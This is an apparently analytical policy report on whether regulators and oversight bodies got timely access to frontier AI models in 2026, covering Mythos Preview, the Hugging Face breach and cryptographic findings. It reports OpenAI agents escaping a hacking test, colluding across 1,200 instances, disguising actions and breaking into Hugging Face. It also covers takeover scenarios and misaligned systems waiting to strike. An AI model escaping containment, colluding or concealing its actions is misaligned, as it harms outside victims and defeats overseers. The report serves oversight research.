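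The government has to supply or rent the secure computers for such copies, and Memorandum 11 calls for a plan to build more of these computers if Congress provides the money. Each installation also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. Because the developer cannot see how people use the model, the agency has to watch for misuse itself.

An installed copy of a model also goes out of date. Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one rather than updating Claude like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations. An agency that installed Mythos Preview on April 7 would have had an outdated model nine weeks later, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. Skipping the tests would let the agency use the new model sooner, but it might then install a version that someone had secretly altered, a danger the Pentagon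 stressed in court.

A government can order its agencies to stop using a model even if they own a copy of it. In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, including products that Anthropic could not have switched off.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Developers of open-weight models cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. These models are therefore the most practical fallback for state regulators and private auditors, since developers are unlikely to give them copies of closed models.

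The main drawback of switching to an open model is lost capability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a Claude model from four months earlier, so an agency that switched to it from Mythos 5 would have fallen behind even Mythos Preview. RUSI notes that open models have been catching up on hacking tests, but that closed models are still better at the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit flaws. The loss would matter most to a red team looking for unknown weaknesses and might hardly affect an analyst who summarises company filings.

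Agencies also need their own or rented computers to run an open-weight model, and staff who can maintain it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a security agency would have to check for hidden behaviour, which is very hard to find, and might decide not to use the model on sensitive material. An agency that had started downloading and testing a replacement on June 12 might not have finished by the time Fable 5 came back.

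## Who held which tools when warnings came in 2026

There were three serious warnings about AI in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. In July, Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, fell back on an open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

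The same five questions apply to each case. Who noticed the problem first? When did oversight bodies hear about it? Could they test the model? Could they use an equally strong model for their own work? What did they do next?

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself discovered the model's abilities before announcing the model on April 7. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an Anthropic official said that month that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

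A briefing on Mythos Preview did not necessarily include access to it. On April 21, Axios reported that more than 40 companies and organisations had the model but CISA did not. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put the number of initial partners at roughly 50. At least two federal bodies had the model by then. The NSA was using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

| Body | What it had | When | Time since April 7 |
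|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview, for its own work | By April 21 | Two weeks at most |
| CAISI | Mythos Preview, for testing | By April 21 | Two weeks at most |
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview, for testing | Early access; exact date unclear | Unclear |
| CISA | Mythos Preview, full access | Around June 8 | About nine weeks |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5, for testing | September | About five months |

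The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It could compare the model with older ones because it had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

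Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The institute also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that point, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version in May, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network that no model had beaten before.

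British testers could therefore check Anthropic's main claim themselves. They needed harder tests to find out how the model would do against real defences, and the institute said it would build them.

CISA was in a worse position because for about two months it had to rely on what Anthropic and others told it about Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Security teams at power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure operators often look to CISA for help deciding which threats to deal with first. It had alternatives, since federal agencies could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through an authorised service from late April, but the newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 in UK AISI's tests.

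CISA still had problems after it got Mythos Preview. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) quotes a US official as saying that the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and it got access at almost the same time as Anthropic released the model's successor, Mythos 5. An earlier start would have helped, but probably by less than nine weeks' worth of work, because CISA was also short of staff and instructions.

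European institutions waited longest. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks depend on. No European institution could see the findings. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, said Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic had offered ENISA access at the end of May.

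The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The June export controls on Mythos 5 may have slowed these talks. By the time the European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA was also testing a second strong model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

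A Commission spokesperson had said in the spring that the AI Office would make sure it got access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA's testing started soon afterwards. It is unclear whether the prospect of enforcement made Anthropic more accommodating, but the offer to ENISA came two months before the powers took effect.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

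| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; staff trace the activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
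| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had the strongest models of anyone involved, including the one that carried out most of the attack, but it took about a week after the break-in ended to work out what had happened. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate. Better models would not have fixed the two problems OpenAI admits to. It had not applied its product safeguards to this test, though it says they would have detected the incident, and leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

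Government bodies learned of the hack late, and in part from the victim. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch on July 20, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI recognised its own agents only after reading Hugging Face's post of July 16. OpenAI replied that the investigation contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. It has also said it spoke to law enforcement and other authorities, but which authorities and when are not public.

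Hugging Face had trouble getting a strong model to help with its investigation, even though several were on sale. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried frontier models through commercial services. Safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

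GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models at hacking, but it was good enough for this job. A public agency with the logs of a hacked hospital could run into the same filters, and would then need either its own open model or a developer's permission to use a less restricted one. Hugging Face also had computers and AI specialists that few agencies can match. OpenAI later added the company to its programme for trusted defenders.

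### The inquiry at OpenAI's offices

Three people carried out the only outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days in its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days.

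The terms limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and how did OpenAI use them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main events, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason about what they were doing?
5. Did they try to hide it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or how well the company had investigated and responded. They also could not study how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed period began on June 26, so it excluded the warning signs in May.

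Within those limits, the inquiry found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the cases METR found were small trials. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

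The investigators could not query the prototype. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the test or find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. UK AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability, but there is no public record of any outside test of the prototype.

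The investigators needed AI to analyze the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters off, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold to 400 million tokens a minute. They spent about $400,000 in free credits. CAISI would have to spend 4 percent of its annual appropriation to buy that much analysis once.

The tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, had serious weaknesses. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to accept an agent's own view of its actions, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied, since it was a weaker relative of the main culprit and had itself taken part in the attack. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no team of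 three could have read the material in six days.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the inquiry. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report marks it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

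According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, covering the causes in training and the developer's planned fixes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI's report discusses its safeguards and the warnings it missed. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but METR did not see the report before publication or check it. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of why it failed to act in May and June.

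### Why California did not get a mandatory report

Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was killed or injured, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

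The law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated on a hacking test at the time. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* came to the same conclusion.

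The exemption exists for a good reason. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose, and having to report every instance would discourage testing and overwhelm the office with reports. But the exemption fits this case badly, because the agents had left the test and harmed a company that had no part in it. A rule based on whether an incident affected an outsider, rather than whether it started in a test, would have covered the breach without requiring reports on ordinary testing.

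State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger. The emergency office replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

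Other authorities had to ask for information. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee requested a briefing from OpenAI in a letter dated July 31 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that policymakers' knowledge of the event depended on voluntary disclosure.

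The EU has a broader reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but the office could not enforce this until three weeks after the breach. There appears to be no public record of a report on Hugging Face, though OpenAI did file one after its agents took over a disused German wiki in a separate incident. The Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident either, so European officials had a right to information about it that California's did not.

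### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 2, 2026, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They explained in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models.

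The companies say they told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and will not publish their methods. They are also withholding exact dates, so nobody outside can judge how prompt they were. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are nevertheless bringing forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

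The American agencies' messages were harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that federal agencies jointly announced they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if an attack is expensive or still some way off, because secrets that must last for decades also need protection against future attacks.

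Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through a US briefing, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* (December 2026). The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat. It is not public whether British mathematicians worked through the findings themselves or relied on American conclusions. If the briefing left out the details, the confirmation adds little to what the NSA had already said.

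Officials could probably check such a finding without a frontier model, because confirming a weakness in cryptography is often much easier than finding one. If a company claims it can work out a secret key that should be impossible to recover, officials can generate a key, keep the secret part to themselves and ask the company to find it. If the company succeeds, they know the claim is true for that kind of key without having seen the method or the model. Where a full attack would need too much computing power, they can repeat the test with shorter keys or have mathematicians read the argument. The NSA employs many people who could do this.

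Even after confirming a weakness, officials would still need access to the model to answer some questions. They would want to know whether it could find more weaknesses, including in the post-quantum standards that everyone is now moving to. The companies' assurance covers only the findings so far, not what a later model might discover. Officials would also want to know how soon someone else could repeat the work, for example by trying weaker models with a few hints. According to the joint statement, American companies are not the only ones doing this research. There is no public account of whether the NSA or CAISI could run such tests on the unreleased models.

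Everyone else had much less information. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies had restricted access to the research. A bank therefore can't tell which of its systems use the affected algorithms, and a private auditor can't check the companies' claim that there is no immediate danger. Secrecy is easy to defend here because details would help attackers long before most organisations could switch. It also does less harm than in the Hugging Face case, since the main remedy is the same whichever algorithms are weak.

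### What the oversight bodies lacked

We can judge how much tools mattered by imagining that every oversight body had the strongest available model from the first day.

CISA would have gained the most from access to Mythos Preview. It knew about the model in April and had obvious work for it, so not having it was a real obstacle for about two months, and for longer for European defenders. Even so, CISA would have needed instructions and staff to make full use of the model, and ENISA waited after the offer because agreeing on security took time.

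California's emergency office would have gained almost nothing from a better model in July, because it had no legal right to a report on the breach. Congress and the state had to wait for OpenAI to disclose it, and OpenAI had missed or misjudged the early signs. A more reliable model would have reduced the errors in METR's analysis, but it would not have widened the seven questions, lifted the redactions or brought back the prototype. With several more weeks, the investigators could also have checked much more of the work by hand.

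In the cryptography case, the US government received the information before the public did and acted on it, and there is no clear evidence of failure inside the government. An agency with an equally strong model might have found the weaknesses first, but nobody has shown that the NSA lacked one. British officials and everyone further from Washington mainly lacked information.

These three cases all come from one year and are not a random sample. Developers disclosed two of them, and the third came to light because the victim noticed it and spoke out. The sample would leave out any danger that an agency detected with its own tools and dealt with quietly, which would make oversight look weaker than it is. It also leaves out incidents that developers kept to themselves, which makes the lack of information look smaller than it is. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed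 models escaping containment, and that silence from other companies did not mean they had had no such incidents. The cases show that oversight can fail for lack of tools, information, authority or time, but not which of these is most common.

| | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face breach | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Anthropic | Hugging Face | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
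| When oversight bodies heard | CISA and the Commerce Department by April; other dates unclear | FBI before July 20; Congress and California apparently through public disclosure | US government before December 2, exact date withheld; British agency through a US briefing |
| Could they test the model? | CAISI and UK AISI could; ENISA got a successor in September | Not the main model after the breach | Not public |
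| Could they use a model as strong? | NSA by April 21; CISA from about June 8 | METR used a weaker model that had also taken part; agencies' access unclear | Not public |
| What they then did | UK AISI published test results and security advice; the NSA used the model on its own work | California held a hearing and opened an investigation; House members asked for a briefing | NSA urged a faster switch to new standards; British agency confirmed the discovery |
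| What they mainly lacked | Tools, then instructions and staff at CISA | Information and authority; time for METR | Information outside the US government; unclear inside it |

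## Whether the same delay matters more when progress is faster

A nine-week wait, like CISA's for Mythos Preview, matters little to an agency if the new model is only slightly better than the one it already uses. It matters more when models improve quickly, because developers pull further ahead in those nine weeks. The danger the agency is trying to prevent may also arrive sooner.

### The argument from gradual progress

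Some writers on AI safety expect gradual progress to keep the people who oversee AI from falling far behind. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, an essay from late 2019, argues this for a "continuous takeoff", in which each new AI system is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those that people use to monitor it. If a new system pursues the wrong goals, people can notice, shut it down and fix the problem in the next one. On this view, failures would look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than like sudden world domination.

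*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a similar hope to Paul Christiano, who later joined CAISI. If AI develops along a gradual exponential curve, people will see that it is transforming the world before the situation becomes desperate. They will have time to test systems slightly below human level and to win government support.

Gradual progress can still be fast. The 2019 essay gives the example of a type of image generator that went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018 through many small improvements. An agency that took four years to buy the latest version would have missed the whole development.

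The argument therefore assumes that new tools reach overseers in time. A developer can use last month's model to monitor this month's, but a regulator may only have a model that is several generations old. The gap between that model and the newest one can be large even if each generation was only a small improvement.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* comes close to stating this assumption. It describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, people use AI to make AI safer, for instance by testing models, forecasting risks and watching for systems that escape control. Carlsmith expects disaster if AI greatly speeds up the first loop but not the second, unless the safety problems turn out to be fairly easy or the world slows AI development considerably. An oversight body can contribute to the second loop only with the models it has.

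Even quick access to frontier AI would not guarantee a good response. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. A defence can be technically possible without anyone building it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* adds that people who see AI overtaking them in many fields might become more careful or hand their decisions over to it entirely.

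A reader of the 2019 essay objected that a misaligned system too weak to win might behave well and wait for a better chance, while trying to make later systems share its goals. The author replied that some systems would try too early and fail, and people would learn from those failures. But overseers can learn only from failures they hear about and can analyse, so this reply also depends on information and tools reaching them.

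### From months of delay to a gap in ability

Suppose an ability doubles every d months and overseers always use the model that developers had L months earlier. Developers are then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Developers' lead in an ability depends on how many times that ability doubles during the delay. With a six-month delay, they are ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if the ability doubles every 12 months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every two months.

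UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has the best figures on doubling times for AI hacking ability. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this time doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

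| Doubling time | Developers' lead with a six-month delay | Delay that would keep the lead at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 6 months |
| 8 months (UK AISI, November 2025) | 1.7 | 4 months |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI, February 2026) | 2.4 | 2.4 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 2 months |
| 2 months | 8 | 1 month |

The last column shows how much oversight bodies would have to shorten the delay to stay equally far behind in capability. If the doubling time halves, the delay has to halve too.

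In the institute's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If an oversight body had that model, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, a developer six months ahead would have a model that could complete tasks of about 39 minutes.

These estimates are uncertain because they rest on few models, and only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend predicted, but the institute could not tell whether progress had sped up again or the two models were exceptions. To compare models over time, it also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what recent models can do.

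The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, a six-month delay means a gap of seven points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, which came out three months apart in late 2024. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in the spring of 2024. On those figures, the gap from a six-month delay nearly doubled, from 4 points to 7.5.

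A steady rise in points is compatible with repeated doubling, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths for this reason. A seven-point gap between scores of around 150 therefore doesn't mean the weaker model is only about 5 percent worse.

Neither measure shows how useful a model is for oversight. Both use tasks with answers that testers can check, whereas an investigator may have to work out what a developer has left out of a report. The measures can't include internal models that nobody outside the developer has tested. They also don't account for how many copies each side can run, so a developer with thousands of agents and an agency with ten would appear equal if they used the same model.

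A smooth trend also hides sudden changes, such as the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested. The gap can therefore widen even when overseers see no new model name or release.

### Whether a warning leaves enough time

A warning is useful only if overseers can act on it before the harm happens. When they need a new tool to understand the warning, the condition is

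time to obtain the tool + time to use it + time to decide < time to harm

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model can find a dangerous flaw in software that water companies use. Attackers will probably be able to find the flaw in 60 days. An agency needs 30 days to get access to the model, 20 days to use it to find out which companies are at risk, and 21 days to decide what to order them to do. That takes 71 days in total, so the decision comes 11 days too late.

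| Change | Obtain | Use | Decide | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 21 | 71 | 11 days late |
| The model works twice as fast | 30 | 10 | 21 | 61 | 1 day late |
| The agency arranges access beforehand | 0 | 20 | 21 | 41 | 19 days to spare |
| Access beforehand, but harm after 30 days | 0 | 20 | 21 | 41 | 11 days late |

In this case, advance access helps more than a model twice as fast. But if progress in AI halves the time to harm, the agency is 11 days late again, even with prompt access. It would then also have to speed up the analysis or the decision, for instance by agreeing in advance which findings would trigger an order.

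The real margin would be smaller, because it is measured from when the danger appears and the developer may take days to notice and report it. Water companies also need time to install a fix after the agency orders it. But some of the work can overlap. Officials can draft possible orders while analysts are still using the model, so a well-prepared agency could take less than the sum of the three times.

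Faster AI progress doesn't speed up every danger equally. This point came up in a July 2025 disagreement about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world and kills humanity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters to protect people from biological attack. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would have been more hopeful if several companies had stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied in the comments that six months "seems fine" because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build.

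Davidson's point is strongest for dangers that depend on building things, such as factories. It is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker can copy a working program to thousands of targets in minutes. An overseer with a six-month delay might cope with a danger that requires construction but not with hacking.

Faster progress also shortens the period in which AI can help with safety at an acceptable risk. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. Suppose this range spans three doublings of ability and overseers get each model six months after its developer does. If ability doubles every four months, developers' models stay in the range for 12 months, and overseers can use such models for the last six. If it doubles every two months, developers' models leave the range just as overseers get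 their first model in it.

Carlsmith thinks this range is a good place to slow AI development, since the extra time could go into safety work with capable models. Slowing down there would also let overseers catch up. If developers stopped at one level for six months, an oversight body with a six-month delay would end the pause with a model as good as the developers'. But Carlsmith warns that the range may be brief or may not exist, and that it may be hard to stop after a race to reach it.

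### Slow adoption by governments

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies and could lose the ability to respond to the dangers AI creates. She blames shortages of money and technical staff, outdated computer systems, poorly organised data and weak incentives. An official who tries a new tool risks blame if it fails and gains little if it works. Companies, by contrast, can go out of business if they fall behind, and those that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next model.

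She expects officials with weak tools to have trouble understanding fast changes and choosing policies in time. They might also be unable to check whether AI companies follow the rules, which would leave the companies to regulate themselves.

According to Vaintrob, a fixed delay produces a growing gap if AI improves faster than linearly. This is true of the absolute difference, but the ratio grows only if the doubling time gets shorter or the delay gets longer. In the example with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's model can handle tasks 23 minutes longer than the overseer's can. After another year at the same doubling time, the overseer's limit would be about 1 hour 34 minutes and the developer's about 3 hours 48 minutes. The difference would have grown to more than two hours, while the ratio would still be 2.4. The absolute difference matters when a job has a fixed size. If reconstructing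 a break-in takes an expert three hours, only the developer's model could do it reliably.

The evidence since Vaintrob published her essay in April 2025 is mixed. Federal customers got GPT-5.6 one day after its public release, so governments can remove much of the purchasing delay when they make it a priority. Vaintrob had allowed for this possibility. But she also listed early access to the best models as a lasting advantage of companies that are already good with technology, and AI developers still have that advantage over everyone else.

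Vaintrob recommends preparing for two bad scenarios. In the first, "state capacity collapse", the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. Independent auditors, institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and agreements among the companies would then have to do some of its work. This is an extreme outcome, since a government that is bad at using AI can still pass laws, raise taxes and send inspectors. More likely, a few agencies with good tools, probably military ones, would take over decisions that civilian regulators can no longer follow. She describes a similar shift of power within the government.

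In the second scenario, agencies adopt AI late and in a rush, after a crisis or a sudden change of political priorities. They skip tests and security measures just when the models have become more capable and more dangerous to use carelessly. Agencies may also have less bargaining power by then, because there may be fewer suppliers. To prepare, she suggests standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow quickly, ready-to-deploy tools, and assured access to frontier models for key agencies in a crisis.

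One objection is that adopting AI could weaken oversight. A regulator that relies on a company's model every day might hesitate to restrict that company, because its own work would suffer. Vaintrob accepts this risk and suggests separating decisions about buying AI from decisions about regulating it. She also argues that an agency with no technical staff is even more dependent, since it can't compare suppliers or recognise a bad product. Using several suppliers would help, though the regulator would still have a stake in the industry as a whole.

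Another objection is that governments may lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the ability. Better tools would not make a government pass a law it did not want. They could still help officials enforce existing rules, and they might change some minds by making a danger easier to demonstrate.

The objection to standby teams and ready-made tools is more practical. However well someone else has prepared a tool, an agency still has to approve it, buy it, connect it to the agency's own data and train staff to use it. In the invented case above, a tool that is ready on day 0 saves no time if the paperwork still takes 30 days. Preparation outside government is therefore most useful when agencies sign the contracts and rehearse with the tools before a crisis.

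### Whether overseers need tools as good as the developers'

Overseers can do some of their work with weaker tools because checking a finding can be easier than making it, as with the cryptographic weaknesses. For example, if a developer reports a way to break into a program, an agency can check it by running the attack on a test copy.

Checking is much harder when a developer reports that it has found no problem. An agency can't confirm this by running one attack, because others might work. It has to search for flaws itself, and a weaker model may miss some that the developer's model could have found. Overseers therefore need strong tools more for checking claims that no problem exists than for confirming reported problems.

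Older models are also enough for many jobs. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. Those released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, which matches CAISI's finding. The gap was larger on a simulated 32-step attack, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considered this result weaker evidence because it had few simulations of long attacks.

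The gap in ability may not have narrowed even though the gap in months has. A delay of 8 months with a doubling time of 8 months gives developers a twofold lead. A delay of 5.5 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months gives them a lead of about 2.3 times. These figures are rough midpoints, but they illustrate how an overseer who relies on open models could get newer models each year and still fall further behind.

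Weaker models can be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For routine work, an agency with little money could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although extra runs don't help with a task the model can't do at all.

Faster progress makes the same delay matter more mainly for jobs that get harder as AI improves. Monitoring a company's newest agents will probably take more ability next year than it does now, because those agents may be better at hiding their actions. Summarising the company's safety report should take about as much ability as it does now, so an older model that can already do it should remain good enough.

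Developers can also lend their models, as OpenAI did to METR's investigators after the Hugging Face breach. A loan costs an oversight body less than permanent access, and developers may be more willing to agree to one. But negotiating the terms only after a warning would take time the investigators need, so a loan works better if both sides have already settled them.

Some bodies, such as California's emergency office after the Hugging Face breach, are limited more by their legal authority than by their tools. In the invented case, officials take 21 days to decide. Even with the best model and instant analysis, they could not stop a danger that does its harm in two weeks unless someone had the power to act sooner.

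But authority and tools can also depend on each other. A court or minister may require strong technical evidence before stopping a release, and an agency may need a strong model to produce that evidence. An agency with the authority to act but weak tools might have to choose between acting on the developer's claims and not acting.

### Giving defenders or overseers the strongest models first

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed "differential access", which means giving people who defend computer systems better access to AI than attackers have. The report describes three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous:

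- Promote Access: developers make lower-risk abilities widely available and help defenders adopt them.
- Manage Access: developers give different groups different levels of access, with more freedom for defenders who can keep a model secure and whose work protects many others.
- Deny by Default: only a few carefully vetted defenders can use the most dangerous abilities.

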